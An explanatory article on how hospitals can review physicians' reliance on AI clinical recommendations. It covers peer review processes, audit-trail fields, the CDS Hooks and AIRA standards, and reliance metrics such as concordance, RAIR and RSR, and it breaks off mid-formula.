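# Reviewing how physicians rely on AI clinical recommendations: peer review and audit trails

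## What does it mean to review a physician's reliance on AI advice?

Reviewing a physician's reliance on AI advice means comparing what an AI tool recommended for a patient with what the physician then did, and judging whether the physician had good reason to follow the recommendation or depart from it. The reviewers are normally other physicians, and the work fits into hospitals' existing peer review.

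A 60-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a headache after a minor fall. Software in his medical record analyses the notes and recommends a CT scan of the head. The physician examines him, finds nothing worrying and sends him home without a scan. A reviewer who opens the case later has four separate things to look at: the advice to scan, the decision not to scan, the standard of care, and the outcome for the man. The standard of care is the care a reasonably competent physician would have given in the same circumstances. Clinical guidelines are evidence of that standard but don't define it.

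A reviewer cannot reliably infer one of these from another. Suppose the man comes back two days later with bleeding inside the skull. The advice now looks wise, but a competent physician might well have sent him home based on the examination. Or suppose he recovers without trouble, but the physician never asked about the blood thinner he was taking, which makes bleeding more likely. The decision may have fallen below the standard despite the good outcome.

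For the purposes of review, an AI recommendation is a patient-specific output that proposes a diagnosis, finding, test, treatment or level of urgency. Much of physicians' AI use does not involve such advice. The American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians in its 2026 survey used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. According to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, 39% used it to summarise research and standards of care, 28% to summarise charts, and only 17% for help with diagnosis.

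AI advice doesn't reliably improve medical decisions. In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) screened 5,850 articles and found 45 relevant studies, in which the tools sometimes improved decisions and sometimes did not. How physicians use the advice may help explain the difference.

### What "following" the advice means

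Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice during care, whether it runs on fixed rules or AI. The tools produce quite different outputs, so what it means to follow them also differs.

A risk alert is a score or banner warning that a patient may be developing a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Often the alert doesn't recommend a treatment. If a physician immediately examines the patient but gives no antibiotics, whether they followed or overrode the alert depends on whether "following" means reassessing the patient or treating them. A department has to choose a definition before it counts how often physicians follow alerts.

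Image-reading software marks suspected abnormalities on scans, and a radiologist follows its advice by including the marked finding in the report. The absence of a mark also matters, because a radiologist may look less carefully at a scan if the software has flagged nothing.

Language-model assistants inside the patient record draft text from the chart, including lists of possible diagnoses and proposed plans. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on which of these products it regulates as medical devices, gives the example of software that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to offer several diagnoses for the clinician to review, revise and finalise. If the software lists five diagnoses and the physician pursues the fourth, the two agreed only if the reviewer counts the whole list rather than just the top entry. Physicians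 can also follow a draft plan in part, keeping half and rewriting the rest.

Physicians' use of chatbots outside the medical record is the hardest to review. The chatbot's answer depends on what the physician chose to include when describing the patient, and the hospital may have no copy of the description or the answer. If the physician acts on the answer, the only trace may be the decision.

An override is a decision that departs from a recommendation the software showed the physician. A physician who never saw the recommendation has not overridden it, even if their decision differs from it.

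Reliance is also different from trust. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, define trust as the physician's belief that the system is reliable, reliance as actual use of its recommendations, and appropriate reliance as use that matches the accuracy of the advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations but still accepted half of them. The study was small and used short written cases, but it gives reviewers a good reason to look at what clinicians did instead of asking them how much they trust the tool.

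Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. The FDA distinguishes errors of commission, where the clinician follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where the clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. It also says the bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the clinician has no time to weigh other information.

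In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Dr. Patel, a hospital physician in Illinois, describes opening a chart and seeing a sepsis banner before reading the history or meeting the patient. Patel then starts by asking why the alert fired instead of what might be wrong. Patel has seen colleagues start antibiotics because an alert raised the possibility of infection, even though the clinical picture did not clearly support it, and has seen others hesitate because they were uncomfortable overriding the system. Patel calls this an "error of deference". In the same article, Dr. Brodkin, also a hospital physician, responds that unaided physicians have biases too, such as fixing too early on one diagnosis, and that an alert can prompt them to reconsider. Brodkin adds that alerts leave a record of when a concern came up, which hospitals can learn from. Both accounts are opinion drawn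 from practice, and they are compatible because alerts can both prevent and cause mistakes.

### How hospitals review physicians

Peer review here means the evaluation of a physician's care by other physicians, organised by a hospital, department or practice. It does not refer to journals' review of manuscripts. The reviewers are usually colleagues, but *The German Quality Network Sepsis*, a study protocol, describes a German initiative of about 400 hospitals in which the reviewers come from other hospitals.

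The most familiar form of review is case review after something has gone wrong. *Code S* describes a 439-bed teaching hospital in Moreno Valley, California, where the cases reviewed include deaths, unexpected adverse outcomes, incident reports and missed quality measures, along with some routine reviews when physicians renew their credentials. This selection would probably catch the man with the headache and the blood thinner if he came back bleeding, but not if he recovered. It would also tend to miss the antibiotic cases Patel describes, because nobody broke a guideline and the notes looked fine.

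US hospitals also routinely monitor every physician through ongoing professional practice evaluation (OPPE). The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires it for anyone who holds privileges, the hospital's permission to do particular kinds of clinical work. Under the Joint Commission requirements in force since January 2026, each department decides what data to collect and the organised medical staff approves the choice. The Joint Commission's explanatory page, *Ongoing Professional Practice Evaluation (OPPE)*, sets a maximum of 12 months between reviews of the data and calls for someone with essentially equal qualifications to judge anything that concerns the quality of care. The results inform the decision to continue, limit or revoke the physician's privileges. The process is uneventful for most physicians, and one hospital system's policy, AdventHealth's *Ongoing Professional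 Practice Evaluation (OPPE)* (2025), specifies that a physician undergoing it is not "under investigation" for reporting purposes.

Focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) is a closer look at one physician for a limited period. Hospitals must do it for every newly granted privilege, and the Joint Commission's *Focused Professional Practice Evaluation (FPPE)* allows no exemption for board certification, experience or reputation. Hospitals may also use it when a question arises about whether a current physician is practising safely. They must define the triggers in advance, which can be single incidents or trends.

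The Joint Commission's examples of OPPE data include length of stay, infection rates after procedures, and whether the physician signed notes on time. None concerns advice from software. Departments choose their own measures, so one could add a measure of how its physicians use an AI tool, but many hospitals have trouble with even basic measures. *Joint Commission Update 2026* (Vargas, 2026) reports that inspectors in 2025 often found hospitals using generic data, such as readmission rates, instead of data specific to the specialty.

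There is a long-running disagreement about whether peer review should score physicians or teach them. Radiology departments tried scoring, in which a second radiologist reread the scan and graded any error on a numerical scale, so that the department could calculate each colleague's error rate. *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach* (Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues, 2020) reports that radiologists under-reported errors and saw little value in the exercise, and that it very rarely identified a poor performer. Many departments have moved to peer learning, in which physicians submit cases with something to teach, reviewers describe the lesson in words, and the individual gets confidential feedback. Peer learning can also meet accreditors' peer review requirements, as does the non-punitive programme run by the abdominal imaging department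 in *Peer Learning and Operationalizing During COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond*.

Sandborg and colleagues extended the idea to every specialty at Stanford's children's hospital. Specialty committees there review cases for faults in systems and teamwork, without attributing anything to named individuals. Separate committees, convened when needed, handle concerns about an individual's competence or behaviour. In an average year, the specialty committees handled about 207 of the 217 reviews, or 95%. (The paper prints 99.5%, but its counts don't support that figure.) This split reflects how the hospital sorts its cases, so it doesn't show how often an individual's judgement was at fault. Committee members rated the process 4.2 out of 5 for being non-punitive, but the physicians whose cases were reviewed might have rated it differently.

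A department that starts reviewing reliance on AI faces the same choice. A personal over-reliance score would closely resemble radiology's old error rate, and physicians would have the same reasons to keep doubtful cases out of it.

### The tool, the physician's use of it, and the patient's care

A review of the tool's accuracy measures how often its recommendations are right across many patients. It doesn't assess the physician's conduct but, confusingly, is sometimes also called peer review. For example, Topol (2025), in *PeerCheck™*, announced a scheme in which physicians evaluate answers from DoxGPT, a chatbot made by Doximity, for accuracy, strength of evidence and bias.

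A review of the physician's use of the tool examines how one physician responded to one recommendation, given what that physician knew and saw at the time. Reviewers need some finding about whether the advice was right, so the tool's accuracy keeps coming up. They also need to know why the physician responded that way. Physicians make the final decision and answer for it, so "the software recommended it" can't be the whole reason.

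The third kind of review covers the care the patient received, whatever prompted it. For the man with the headache, that includes whether anyone told him to come back if he got worse, which the software's output may not have covered.

Reviews of the patient's care, the AI tool, and the physician's use of the tool can reach different verdicts on the same case. Suppose a physician closed the tool's recommendation for a CT scan without reading it, and the scan was unnecessary. The patient's care was fine. The tool was wrong in this case but may still be excellent overall. The physician's use of it was poor, because a physician who closes recommendations unread will eventually miss a good one. A reviewer who checks only the patient's care won't find this problem.

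A review should also consider the physician's working conditions. *AAPM Medical physics practice guideline 15.A*, written for hospital physicists, separates peer review from a compliance audit and has the reviewer check whether the person under review had suitable tools and a reasonable workload. If a physician closes alerts without reading them because forty arrive in a shift, the alerts probably need to be fixed.

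### Right or wrong advice, followed or rejected

Once independent reviewers have decided what the right course was (adjudication), each physician's response to a recommendation falls into one of four groups. The labels below come from *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, an experiment outside medicine, and the examples are from the emergency department.

| | Physician follows the advice | Physician rejects the advice |
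|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate acceptance: the patient needs a scan and gets one | Under-reliance: the patient needs a scan and doesn't get one |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance: the patient gets a scan he doesn't need | Appropriate rejection: the physician rightly leaves out the scan |

The table is easiest to apply when there are only two options. With more, a physician can reject the wrong antibiotic and prescribe another wrong one, or reject good advice and choose an equally good alternative. Rejecting correct advice therefore counts as under-reliance only if the physician's final decision is wrong.

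Concordance is the share of cases in which the final decision agrees with the recommendation. It is easy to calculate but measures quality poorly. Suppose a tool advises for or against a scan in 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. Dr. A always follows it, for 100% concordance and 90 correct decisions. Dr. B overrides it 15 times, catching all 10 of its errors but rejecting 5 good recommendations, and gets 95 right. Dr. C also overrides it 15 times, but only when it is right, and follows all 10 errors, getting 75 right. B and C both have 85% concordance, although B makes 20 more correct decisions. A hospital that rewarded agreement would rank A first, and one that rewarded independence would rank B and C equally.

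AI tools and physicians both make mistakes, so reviewers can't use either as the standard for judging the other. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a comparison at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles in which raters judged 77% of an AI system's treatment recommendations optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians' decisions. Although the AI did better overall, nearly a quarter of its recommendations were not judged optimal. According to *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a reviewer wants to see reliance that changes with the quality of the recommendation.

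Agreement is also a weak measure because it may not reflect reliance at all. A physician who orders the recommended scan may have intended to order it anyway. In the face-matching experiment, where people judged whether two faces belonged to the same person, participants' first decisions already matched the AI's in 89% of the cases where the AI was right. To tell whether the advice influenced a physician, a reviewer needs a record of what the physician decided before seeing it. A banner like the one Patel describes is already on the screen when the chart opens, so the physician has no chance to decide first.

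## What must be recorded to compare the advice with the decision?

To compare a physician's decision with a tool's advice, a reviewer needs to know what patient data the tool received, which tool and version produced the advice, exactly what it advised, and when the advice appeared. The reviewer also needs to know whether the physician opened the advice, what the physician had decided beforehand, the final order or report, the reason for any departure from the advice, and what later happened to the patient. An audit trail links all of this under one case number, along with the identities of the patient and the physician.

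The log below is invented and continues the case of the 60-year-old man with a headache after a fall. In this hospital, the software shows its advice only after the physician has entered a provisional plan.

| Field | Entry | What a reviewer couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data sent | 14:15. Age, triage note, vital signs. Medication list empty | Whether the tool had the facts it needed |
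| Tool and version | Head-injury tool, version 3.2 | Whether other cases involved the same software |
| Exact output | "CT head recommended: headache after fall" | Whether the tool recommended a scan or only listed it as an option |
| First decision | 14:17. No scan, discharge | Whether the advice changed the physician's mind |
| Time shown | 14:18. One-line banner | Whether the advice arrived in time to matter |
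| Opened | 14:19, for 12 seconds | Whether the physician looked beyond the banner |
| Reason for departure | 14:20. "Normal examination, low risk" | Whether the physician weighed the advice or just dismissed it |
| Final order | 14:41. Discharged, no scan | Whether the physician really departed from the advice |
| Later outcome | Day 2. Returned with bleeding inside the skull. Takes a blood thinner | Whether events bore out the advice |

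The physician had already decided against a scan, looked at the advice for 12 seconds and kept to the plan. The log also shows that the tool had no information about the blood thinner and that the physician's reason doesn't mention it, so both missed the same fact. If the log had included only the recommendation and the discharge, reviewers would have had no evidence of this, and it would have looked as if the tool was simply right and the physician wrong.

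### Filling in the fields

MedLog is the most developed proposal for logging medical AI. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports on its trial in four deployments in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. MedLog creates a record each time a model runs. Each record has nine fields: a header with timestamps and an event number, the model and its version, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts such as retrieved documents, the outputs, the outcomes, and user feedback. A message opens the record when the model starts, and later messages add to it, so a hospital can attach an outcome weeks afterwards.

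A hospital could reasonably start from MedLog's list, but the list centres on the model, and a review of reliance needs more information about the physician. The list has no field for the physician's first decision, and its header timestamps record when the model ran, which may not be when the advice appeared on screen.

Sometimes the advice never reaches the physician. In an intensive care unit in Bern, Noori and colleagues logged the alarms from a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, and found that 16.5% came in the first hour after admission, when physicians were already watching the patient closely. The unit stopped passing those alarms on to physicians. A reviewer who had only the model's outputs could mistake the withheld alarms for ones that physicians ignored.

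The Bern pilot also shows why the model's inputs should be recorded. The model's risk scores fell as the patient's last laboratory result got older, from 0.18 when the result was under 2 hours old to 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. The scores fell even in patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours. A physician could easily mistake such a low score for good news. A reviewer would need to know the age of the laboratory data to see that the score was low because nobody had tested the patient recently.

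Hospitals should store the AI's exact output because they may not be able to reproduce it. At the University of California San Diego, a language model answered questions about patients' charts for sepsis quality reports. When the hospital repeated a question about the same patient, pairs of answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when the question was about identifying an infection. Rerunning a tool months later, perhaps on a newer version, is even less likely to reproduce what the physician saw.

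The AI model's version can be hard to find out. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health in which 22 clinicians used chart summaries from a GPT-4 model built into their record system. The clinicians couldn't see which version they were using, and the vendor's documentation indicated only that it was consistent with GPT-4-turbo. Hospitals may have to ask vendors to send the version number with every output.

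The log also has to track orders for a while after an alert, because a physician's first response may not last. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reports that many physicians who seemed to heed a medication alert later reissued the same prescription. The researchers therefore counted an identical prescription for the same patient within 48 hours as an override.

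Software can infer some overrides from orders. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, an emergency department study, counted a drug interaction alert as overridden if the physician ordered both drugs. A doctor and a nurse independently reviewed samples of each alert type to check the accuracy of rules like this one. Any department that relies on such rules should do the same, since a mistake in a rule would affect every physician's figures.

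Reasons for departing from the advice are most useful if the physician enters them when making the decision, before anyone knows the outcome. But if only physicians who depart from the advice have to explain themselves, following it becomes the easier choice. A department worried about over-reliance could also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the physician agreed with the advice.

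Recording a first decision also takes time. It would be unwise to delay an urgent alert to get one, so this is more practical for a sample of less urgent cases. The software must also be able to withhold its advice until the first decision is recorded, whereas the NYU summaries appeared as soon as the clinician opened the chart.

A dismissed alert can look different once the patient's outcome is known. In a hospital in Ho Chi Minh City, Noori and colleagues logged alerts from a model that predicts when tetanus will get worse, and examined those for one patient. At the bedside, the clinician had dismissed or been unsure about five alerts that came in the six hours before the patient progressed to the most severe grade. The clinician had also not confirmed another 20 alerts, which the researchers counted as false alarms because they came more than six hours away from any such change.

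Recording all this produces a lot of data. The Bern pilot generated 223,840 records from 212 patients in 114 days. Noori and colleagues suggest keeping full detail during pilots and after major updates, and sampling at other times. Legal duties and the possibility that records will be disclosed in lawsuits also affect what a hospital keeps and for how long.

### Why access logs don't reveal reliance

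Electronic record systems already log who opened what and when. Eberhard, Apathy and Johnson (2026), in *Clinical Audit Logs as Multi-Axial Traces of Care Delivery*, give the example of an emergency physician who opens a scan result at 07:42, six minutes after a stroke alert. The log records this as one row, which may include the time, the user and role, the patient, the action, the item opened and the workstation. The row doesn't record what the physician concluded from the scan or whether the alert was why they opened it, so a reader has to infer that from the surrounding rows. According to Noori and colleagues, these logs also don't capture the use of AI models, so the advice is missing.

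Amroze, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, tested how much researchers can infer from such logs. They traced 799 alerts sent to the electronic inboxes of 75 primary care physicians at a Massachusetts medical group. The alerts were about medication concerns in older patients who had just left hospital. The alert system was not AI, but the problem of inference is the same.

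The intended physician opened 627 of the alerts, and staff or other clinicians opened the rest. The researchers could follow what happened next for 616 of the 627. In 208 of these cases (34%), the physician looked at the patient's chart within five minutes. The researchers also looked for any action by the physician up to the end of the following day, including on alerts that someone else had opened, and found it for another 330. They found no action for the remaining 261 alerts.

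"Action" included viewing any part of the patient's chart, which a physician might well do anyway for someone who has just come out of hospital. The 538 alerts counted as leading to action may therefore include some that made no difference. The other 261 weren't necessarily ignored, because physicians who didn't go straight to the chart kept the alert open for a median of 15 seconds, which may be long enough to read a short message and correctly decide that nothing needs doing. Amroze and colleagues note that it is difficult to prove an alert caused what followed.

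The odds that the physician would go straight to the chart were about four times as high for alerts that recommended a medication change as for alerts that only gave information, and about twice as high for alerts that recommended a test. This is some evidence that the alerts influenced behaviour, but because it compares groups of alerts, it can't show what happened in any one case.

The log's codes were so obscure that Amroze and colleagues had to create simulated patients, have a physician click through their charts, and then search the log for the entries those clicks produced. They advise planning how to use log data before a study begins, which is also good advice for a department about to install an AI tool.

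The Bern pilot had the same problem with cause and effect. Patients had a lactate test, which helps detect circulatory failure, in 74% of the four-hour periods after an alarm, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. The alarms may have prompted physicians to order the tests, but Noori and colleagues point out that a patient's deterioration could have triggered the alarm and separately led the physician to order the test.

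An alert may disappear because a physician acted on it or because the patient finished the drug, so tracking disappearance doesn't show whether the physician followed the advice either. *Event Analysis for Automated Estimation of Absent and Persistent Medication Alerts* analysed 11,428 alerts shown during hospital stays and classed 6,413 (56%) as absent, meaning they later disappeared. The share was 81% for drug interaction alerts and 48% for duplicate prescription alerts.

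Access logs are still useful for narrower questions, such as whether anyone opened the advice before the patient went home. Eberhard and colleagues consider it high-risk to use the logs to assess individual physicians, and think this use needs its own justification and oversight.

### Alerts: the CDS Hooks feedback message

HL7's *CDS Hooks* is a technical standard for connecting decision support to record systems. (HL7 is an organisation that writes standards for health data.) When a physician does something like open a chart or sign an order, the record system sends a request to the decision support service. The service returns its advice as one or more "cards", which can contain information, suggestions or links. The record system can then report back on what the physician did with each card. If the head-injury tool worked this way, the feedback might look like this:

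```
{
  "feedback": [{
    "card": "5b0e7a34-91c2-4d0f-8a6e-2f7c1d93b604",
    "outcome": "overridden",
    "overrideReason": {
      "userComment": "Normal examination, low risk"
    },
    "outcomeTimestamp": "2026-11-03T14:20:00Z"
  }]
}
```

- `card` is the unique identifier of the card the physician responded to.
- `outcome` has two possible values, `accepted` and `overridden`.
- `acceptedSuggestions` appears only when the outcome is `accepted`. It lists which of the card's suggestions the physician took, so a reviewer can see partial acceptance.
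- `overrideReason` is optional. It can hold a reason the physician picked from a list (such as "Patient refused"), a free-text comment, or both. HL7 doesn't prescribe a standard list, so two hospitals' reasons may not be comparable.
- `outcomeTimestamp` is when the physician acted on the card. It isn't when the card appeared, so it can't show how long the physician had to consider the advice.

None of these fields names the patient or the physician. To find out who they were, the hospital has to match the card's identifier to the original request. The identifier is optional, and if the service leaves it out, the record system sends no feedback about that card.

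The biggest gap in the feedback comes from cards that physicians don't interact with. The record system sends nothing about these cards, partly because the physician might still act on them later. Reviewers therefore can't tell from the feedback whether a physician never noticed the card recommending a CT scan, read it and disagreed, or agreed and ordered the scan through the usual menu.

Counting only the cards that physicians click on can badly distort the acceptance rate. Suppose a tool shows 100 cards, and physicians accept 20, override 10 and don't click on the other 70. The acceptance rate is two-thirds among the cards they clicked on, but they clicked to accept only a fifth of all the cards, and nobody knows how many of the other 70 they followed by another route.

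Cards that only link to an app pose a similar problem. In the developer discussion *Using OverrideReason / Feedback outside suggestion*, Raj M (2020) did not expect the record system to send any feedback when a physician accepted such a card by opening the app.

The next version seems unlikely to close the gap, because HL7's *Definitions for the CDSHooksFeedback logical model* still allows only `accepted` and `overridden` in the draft of version 3.0.0. Hospitals can work around this by having the record system log every card it displays and then checking the patient's later orders. Logging the cards that the service returns isn't enough, because the standard lets the record system decide whether to show them.

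### Images: the AIRA profile

Image-reading software has a more detailed scheme. IHE's *AI Result Assessment for Imaging (AIRA)* (2025) specifies how to record a radiologist's or another program's assessment of each AI result. IHE (Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise) publishes specifications for connecting health software. It released this version in June 2025 for trial implementation, so details may change after testing. AIRA gives each result one of six statuses.

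| Status | Meaning | Kept in the clinical results by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The assessor considers the result correct | Yes |
| Modified | The assessor changed the result to make it correct | Yes, as changed |
| Added | The assessor added something the AI missed | Yes |
| Rejected | The assessor considers the result incorrect | No |
| Unassessed | Nobody has assessed the result | No |
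| Unable to assess | It remains unclear whether the result is correct | No |

Suppose the software marks three nodules on a chest scan. The radiologist accepts the first, corrects the measurement of the second, rejects the third, and adds a fourth that the software missed. The system then creates a new set of results with the three confirmed nodules, and a separate status document that covers all four. It marks the original set "Rejected for Quality Reasons", and the image archive hides that set from ordinary clinical use so that other clinicians don't see the false nodule. The department keeps the original set as evidence of what the software reported, and quality reviewers can retrieve it if the hospital has given them access.

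The "Rejected" label on the original set can mislead reviewers. The system may apply it when a verified copy replaces the original, even if the radiologist agreed with every result. Reviewers should tally the status of each result rather than the number of hidden files.

Each assessment also names one "Verifying Observer", the person responsible for it. If a second radiologist reassesses the results, the second name replaces the first. To see how the original radiologist responded, a reviewer has to go back to the earlier version.

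AIRA sets no criteria for judging whether a result is correct, and leaves the department responsible for ensuring that assessments are correct. "Accepted" means only that the assessor considered the result correct, so a false nodule accepted by mistake gets the same status as a real one. The status may not reflect a human's view of the AI result, because AIRA also allows software to compare the result with the radiologist's report. Reviewers should check the status document for the code that identifies these comparisons, because a radiologist who never looked at the AI's marks could otherwise seem to have accepted them.

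AIRA's records can also be incomplete, because in everyday reporting radiologists may assess only the findings they want to put in the report and leave correct but unimportant ones unassessed. IHE warns that these assessments alone are of limited use for performance statistics. Quality review needs a status for every result. AIRA also works only for results in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. If the software delivers its findings as a PDF inside a DICOM file, the radiologist can accept or reject only the whole document.

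### Long answers in free text

Language models produce the least uniform advice. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines a tool at Duke University's health system that searches and summarises patient records. Over 11 months, 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks with 46,485 distinct prompts. Prompts vary so much that a reviewer can't guess what a physician asked, so the log has to keep the full prompt as well as the answer.

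Another reason to record the prompt is that a physician who writes "probably migraine, I don't think he needs a scan" may get that opinion back as advice. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that what clinicians write can push models toward either kind of recommendation. If the physician's decision then matches the advice, the match may reflect the physician's influence on the model rather than reliance on it.

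The next step is to break the answer into separate proposals that a reviewer can compare with orders. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of mental health advice, extracted 494,328 interventions from 35,055 chatbot answers, or about 14 per answer. It classed 85.3% as recommended, 8.8% as advised against, 4.3% as mentioned without a position, and 1.6% as both recommended and advised against. So searching an answer for "CT" isn't enough, because the answer may advise against the scan.

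Conditional advice needs its own rule for what counts as a recommendation. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* counted an action as recommended if a reasonable clinician reading the answer would conclude that the model was recommending it as part of its own plan for the case. Under this test, "perform X if stable" can count as a recommendation, provided that X is clearly a step in the model's plan.

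A department can then look for matching orders within a set period, such as 24 hours, and have a clinician check a sample of the matches. Some good advice, such as asking the man with the headache about blood thinners, won't have a matching order, and the only record of it would be a line in the notes. A match also doesn't show that the physician got the idea from the AI's answer.

An experiment on lung cancer had this limit. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 250 physicians from 98 institutions write treatment plans for nine cases each. The physicians worked on three cases unaided, three with reference material, and three with an AI tool that drew on the same material. AI judges scored the 2,250 plans on how fully they met requirements that senior physicians had set for each case. The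 average score was 53 out of 100 unaided, 61 with the reference material and 66 with the AI tool.

Access to the tool clearly improved the plans by this measure. But the researchers kept only the final texts, which don't show which parts of the AI's advice the physicians viewed, adopted, modified or rejected. The study therefore can't explain why the tool's own plans, written for the same cases in the same format, scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who had access to it. The physicians may have skipped some of the advice, read it and disagreed, or agreed but not bothered to write it down. A peer reviewer would treat these possibilities very differently. Wang and colleagues call for future studies to record what physicians do with each part of the advice.

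One way to avoid the problem is to restrict the tool's output. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) describes a system that chooses from a predefined set of options and records the evidence available at each stage and the probability it gave each option. The physician can approve, modify or reject a proposed order, which is much easier to log than a response to several paragraphs, but the system can't propose anything outside its list. It was evaluated on past cases, so we don't yet know how physicians would use it in practice.

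None of this helps when physicians use a chatbot outside the record. In *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care*, a survey of Korean psychiatrists, one respondent had used a paid ChatGPT account for medication questions and found it useful in the clinic, but often noticed inaccuracies and even serious errors. Another thought many physicians had probably used such tools informally to check drug interactions.

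If a physician prescribes a wrong dose that such a chatbot suggested, the reviewer sees only an ordinary prescribing error. Hospitals can offer an approved tool inside the record, or ask physicians to save the full exchange with their notes. Saved exchanges are better than nothing, but they will probably come from the more careful physicians and cover questions they didn't mind a colleague reading.

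## How is reliance calculated from the records?

The simplest figures are concordance and the override rate, which is the share of recommendations shown to a physician that they override. If every decision counts as either concordant or an override, the two figures add up to 100%, so a department that reports both gives no more information than if it reported one.

As with Drs. B and C earlier, physicians with the same rate can have very different results. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations about head scans, and 900 are right. Dr. D and Dr. E both override 10% of them. Dr. D overrides the 100 wrong ones and makes no errors. Dr. E overrides 80 right ones and 20 wrong ones, and so makes 160 errors, 80 from rejecting good advice and 80 from following bad advice.

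Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) showed in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that agreement and accuracy are only loosely connected. If a two-option tool is right 90% of the time and a physician follows it 90% of the time, the physician's accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Overriding 100 recommendations at random would give an accuracy of about 82%. Dr. E's accuracy is 84%, so those overrides were barely better than chance.

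The switch fraction is a slightly better measure than the agreement rate. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer, so it excludes cases where the physician already agreed with the tool. But in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that neither measure shows whether the advice was right.

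### RAIR and RSR

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed two measures that do consider whether the advice was right. Both compare the person's decisions before and after seeing the advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the advice could have corrected a mistake, and relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where it could have caused one.

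RAIR = (first decision wrong, advice right, physician adopts the advice) ÷ (first decision wrong, advice right)

RSR = (first decision right, advice wrong, physician keeps the first decision) ÷ (first decision right, advice wrong)

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose Dr. F handles 200 yes-or-no cases, recording a first decision in each.

| First decision | Advice | Cases | Final decision right | Measure |
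|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | 140 | Neither |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 | RAIR = 30/40 = 75% |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 9 | RSR = 9/15 = 60% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | Neither |

The hospital could not fill in this table without the first decisions. It would know that Dr. F followed correct advice 170 times, but not that the advice changed the decision in only 30 of those cases. It would also know that Dr. F followed wrong advice in 11 of 20 cases, but not that Dr. F had already made the same mistake in 5 of those 11.

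Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first decision matched the advice. If the first decision, the advice and the final decision are all the same, no one can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Leaving these cases out makes sense for measurement, but a peer reviewer should still read the 5 cases where Dr. F and the tool were both wrong. The tool's agreement may have reassured Dr. F and prevented a second look, and neither measure would show that.

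The two measures are more useful together, because a physician can get a perfect RAIR by accepting every recommendation and a perfect RSR by rejecting every one. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and some of them also saw which words had influenced the AI. RAIR was 30% without these explanations and 39% with them, while RSR was about 70% in both groups. People given explanations therefore accepted more good advice without clearly accepting more bad advice, which a rise in concordance alone couldn't have shown.

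Another test assesses the physician and tool as a team. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate overall if the final decisions are more accurate than both the person's unaided decisions and the AI's advice. Dr. F was right in 155 cases at first and 179 in the end, a net gain of 24, but narrowly fails the test because the tool was right in 180. The test is demanding, and failing it is only weak evidence about whether Dr. F's care was acceptable.

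Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. They say this doesn't separate how often people side with the AI when they disagree with it from how well they choose when to do so. For example, a physician might know that the tool is right in 80% of their disagreements but be unable to tell which 80%. This physician would make the fewest errors by always siding with the tool. But the physician's RSR would then be zero, and a reviewer would find over-reliance whenever the tool was wrong.

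This is a good reason not to treat a low RSR as proof of poor judgement. The reviewer needs to find out whether anything in the chart or the examination could have alerted the physician to the error. Guo and colleagues address the problem by comparing people with an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information. That works in an experiment but would be hard in a hospital, which would have to estimate for every case how likely the physician and the tool each were to be right.

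### What can be estimated without a first decision

Most hospital records have no first decision. If independent reviewers have judged what the right answer was, a department can still count the four combinations of right or wrong advice, followed or rejected. For two-option decisions, Schoeffer and colleagues show that it can even recover these four figures from three totals, which helps when a vendor or a published study gives only summary results. Their equations reduce to:

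Right advice followed = (final accuracy + concordance + tool accuracy − 100%) ÷ 2

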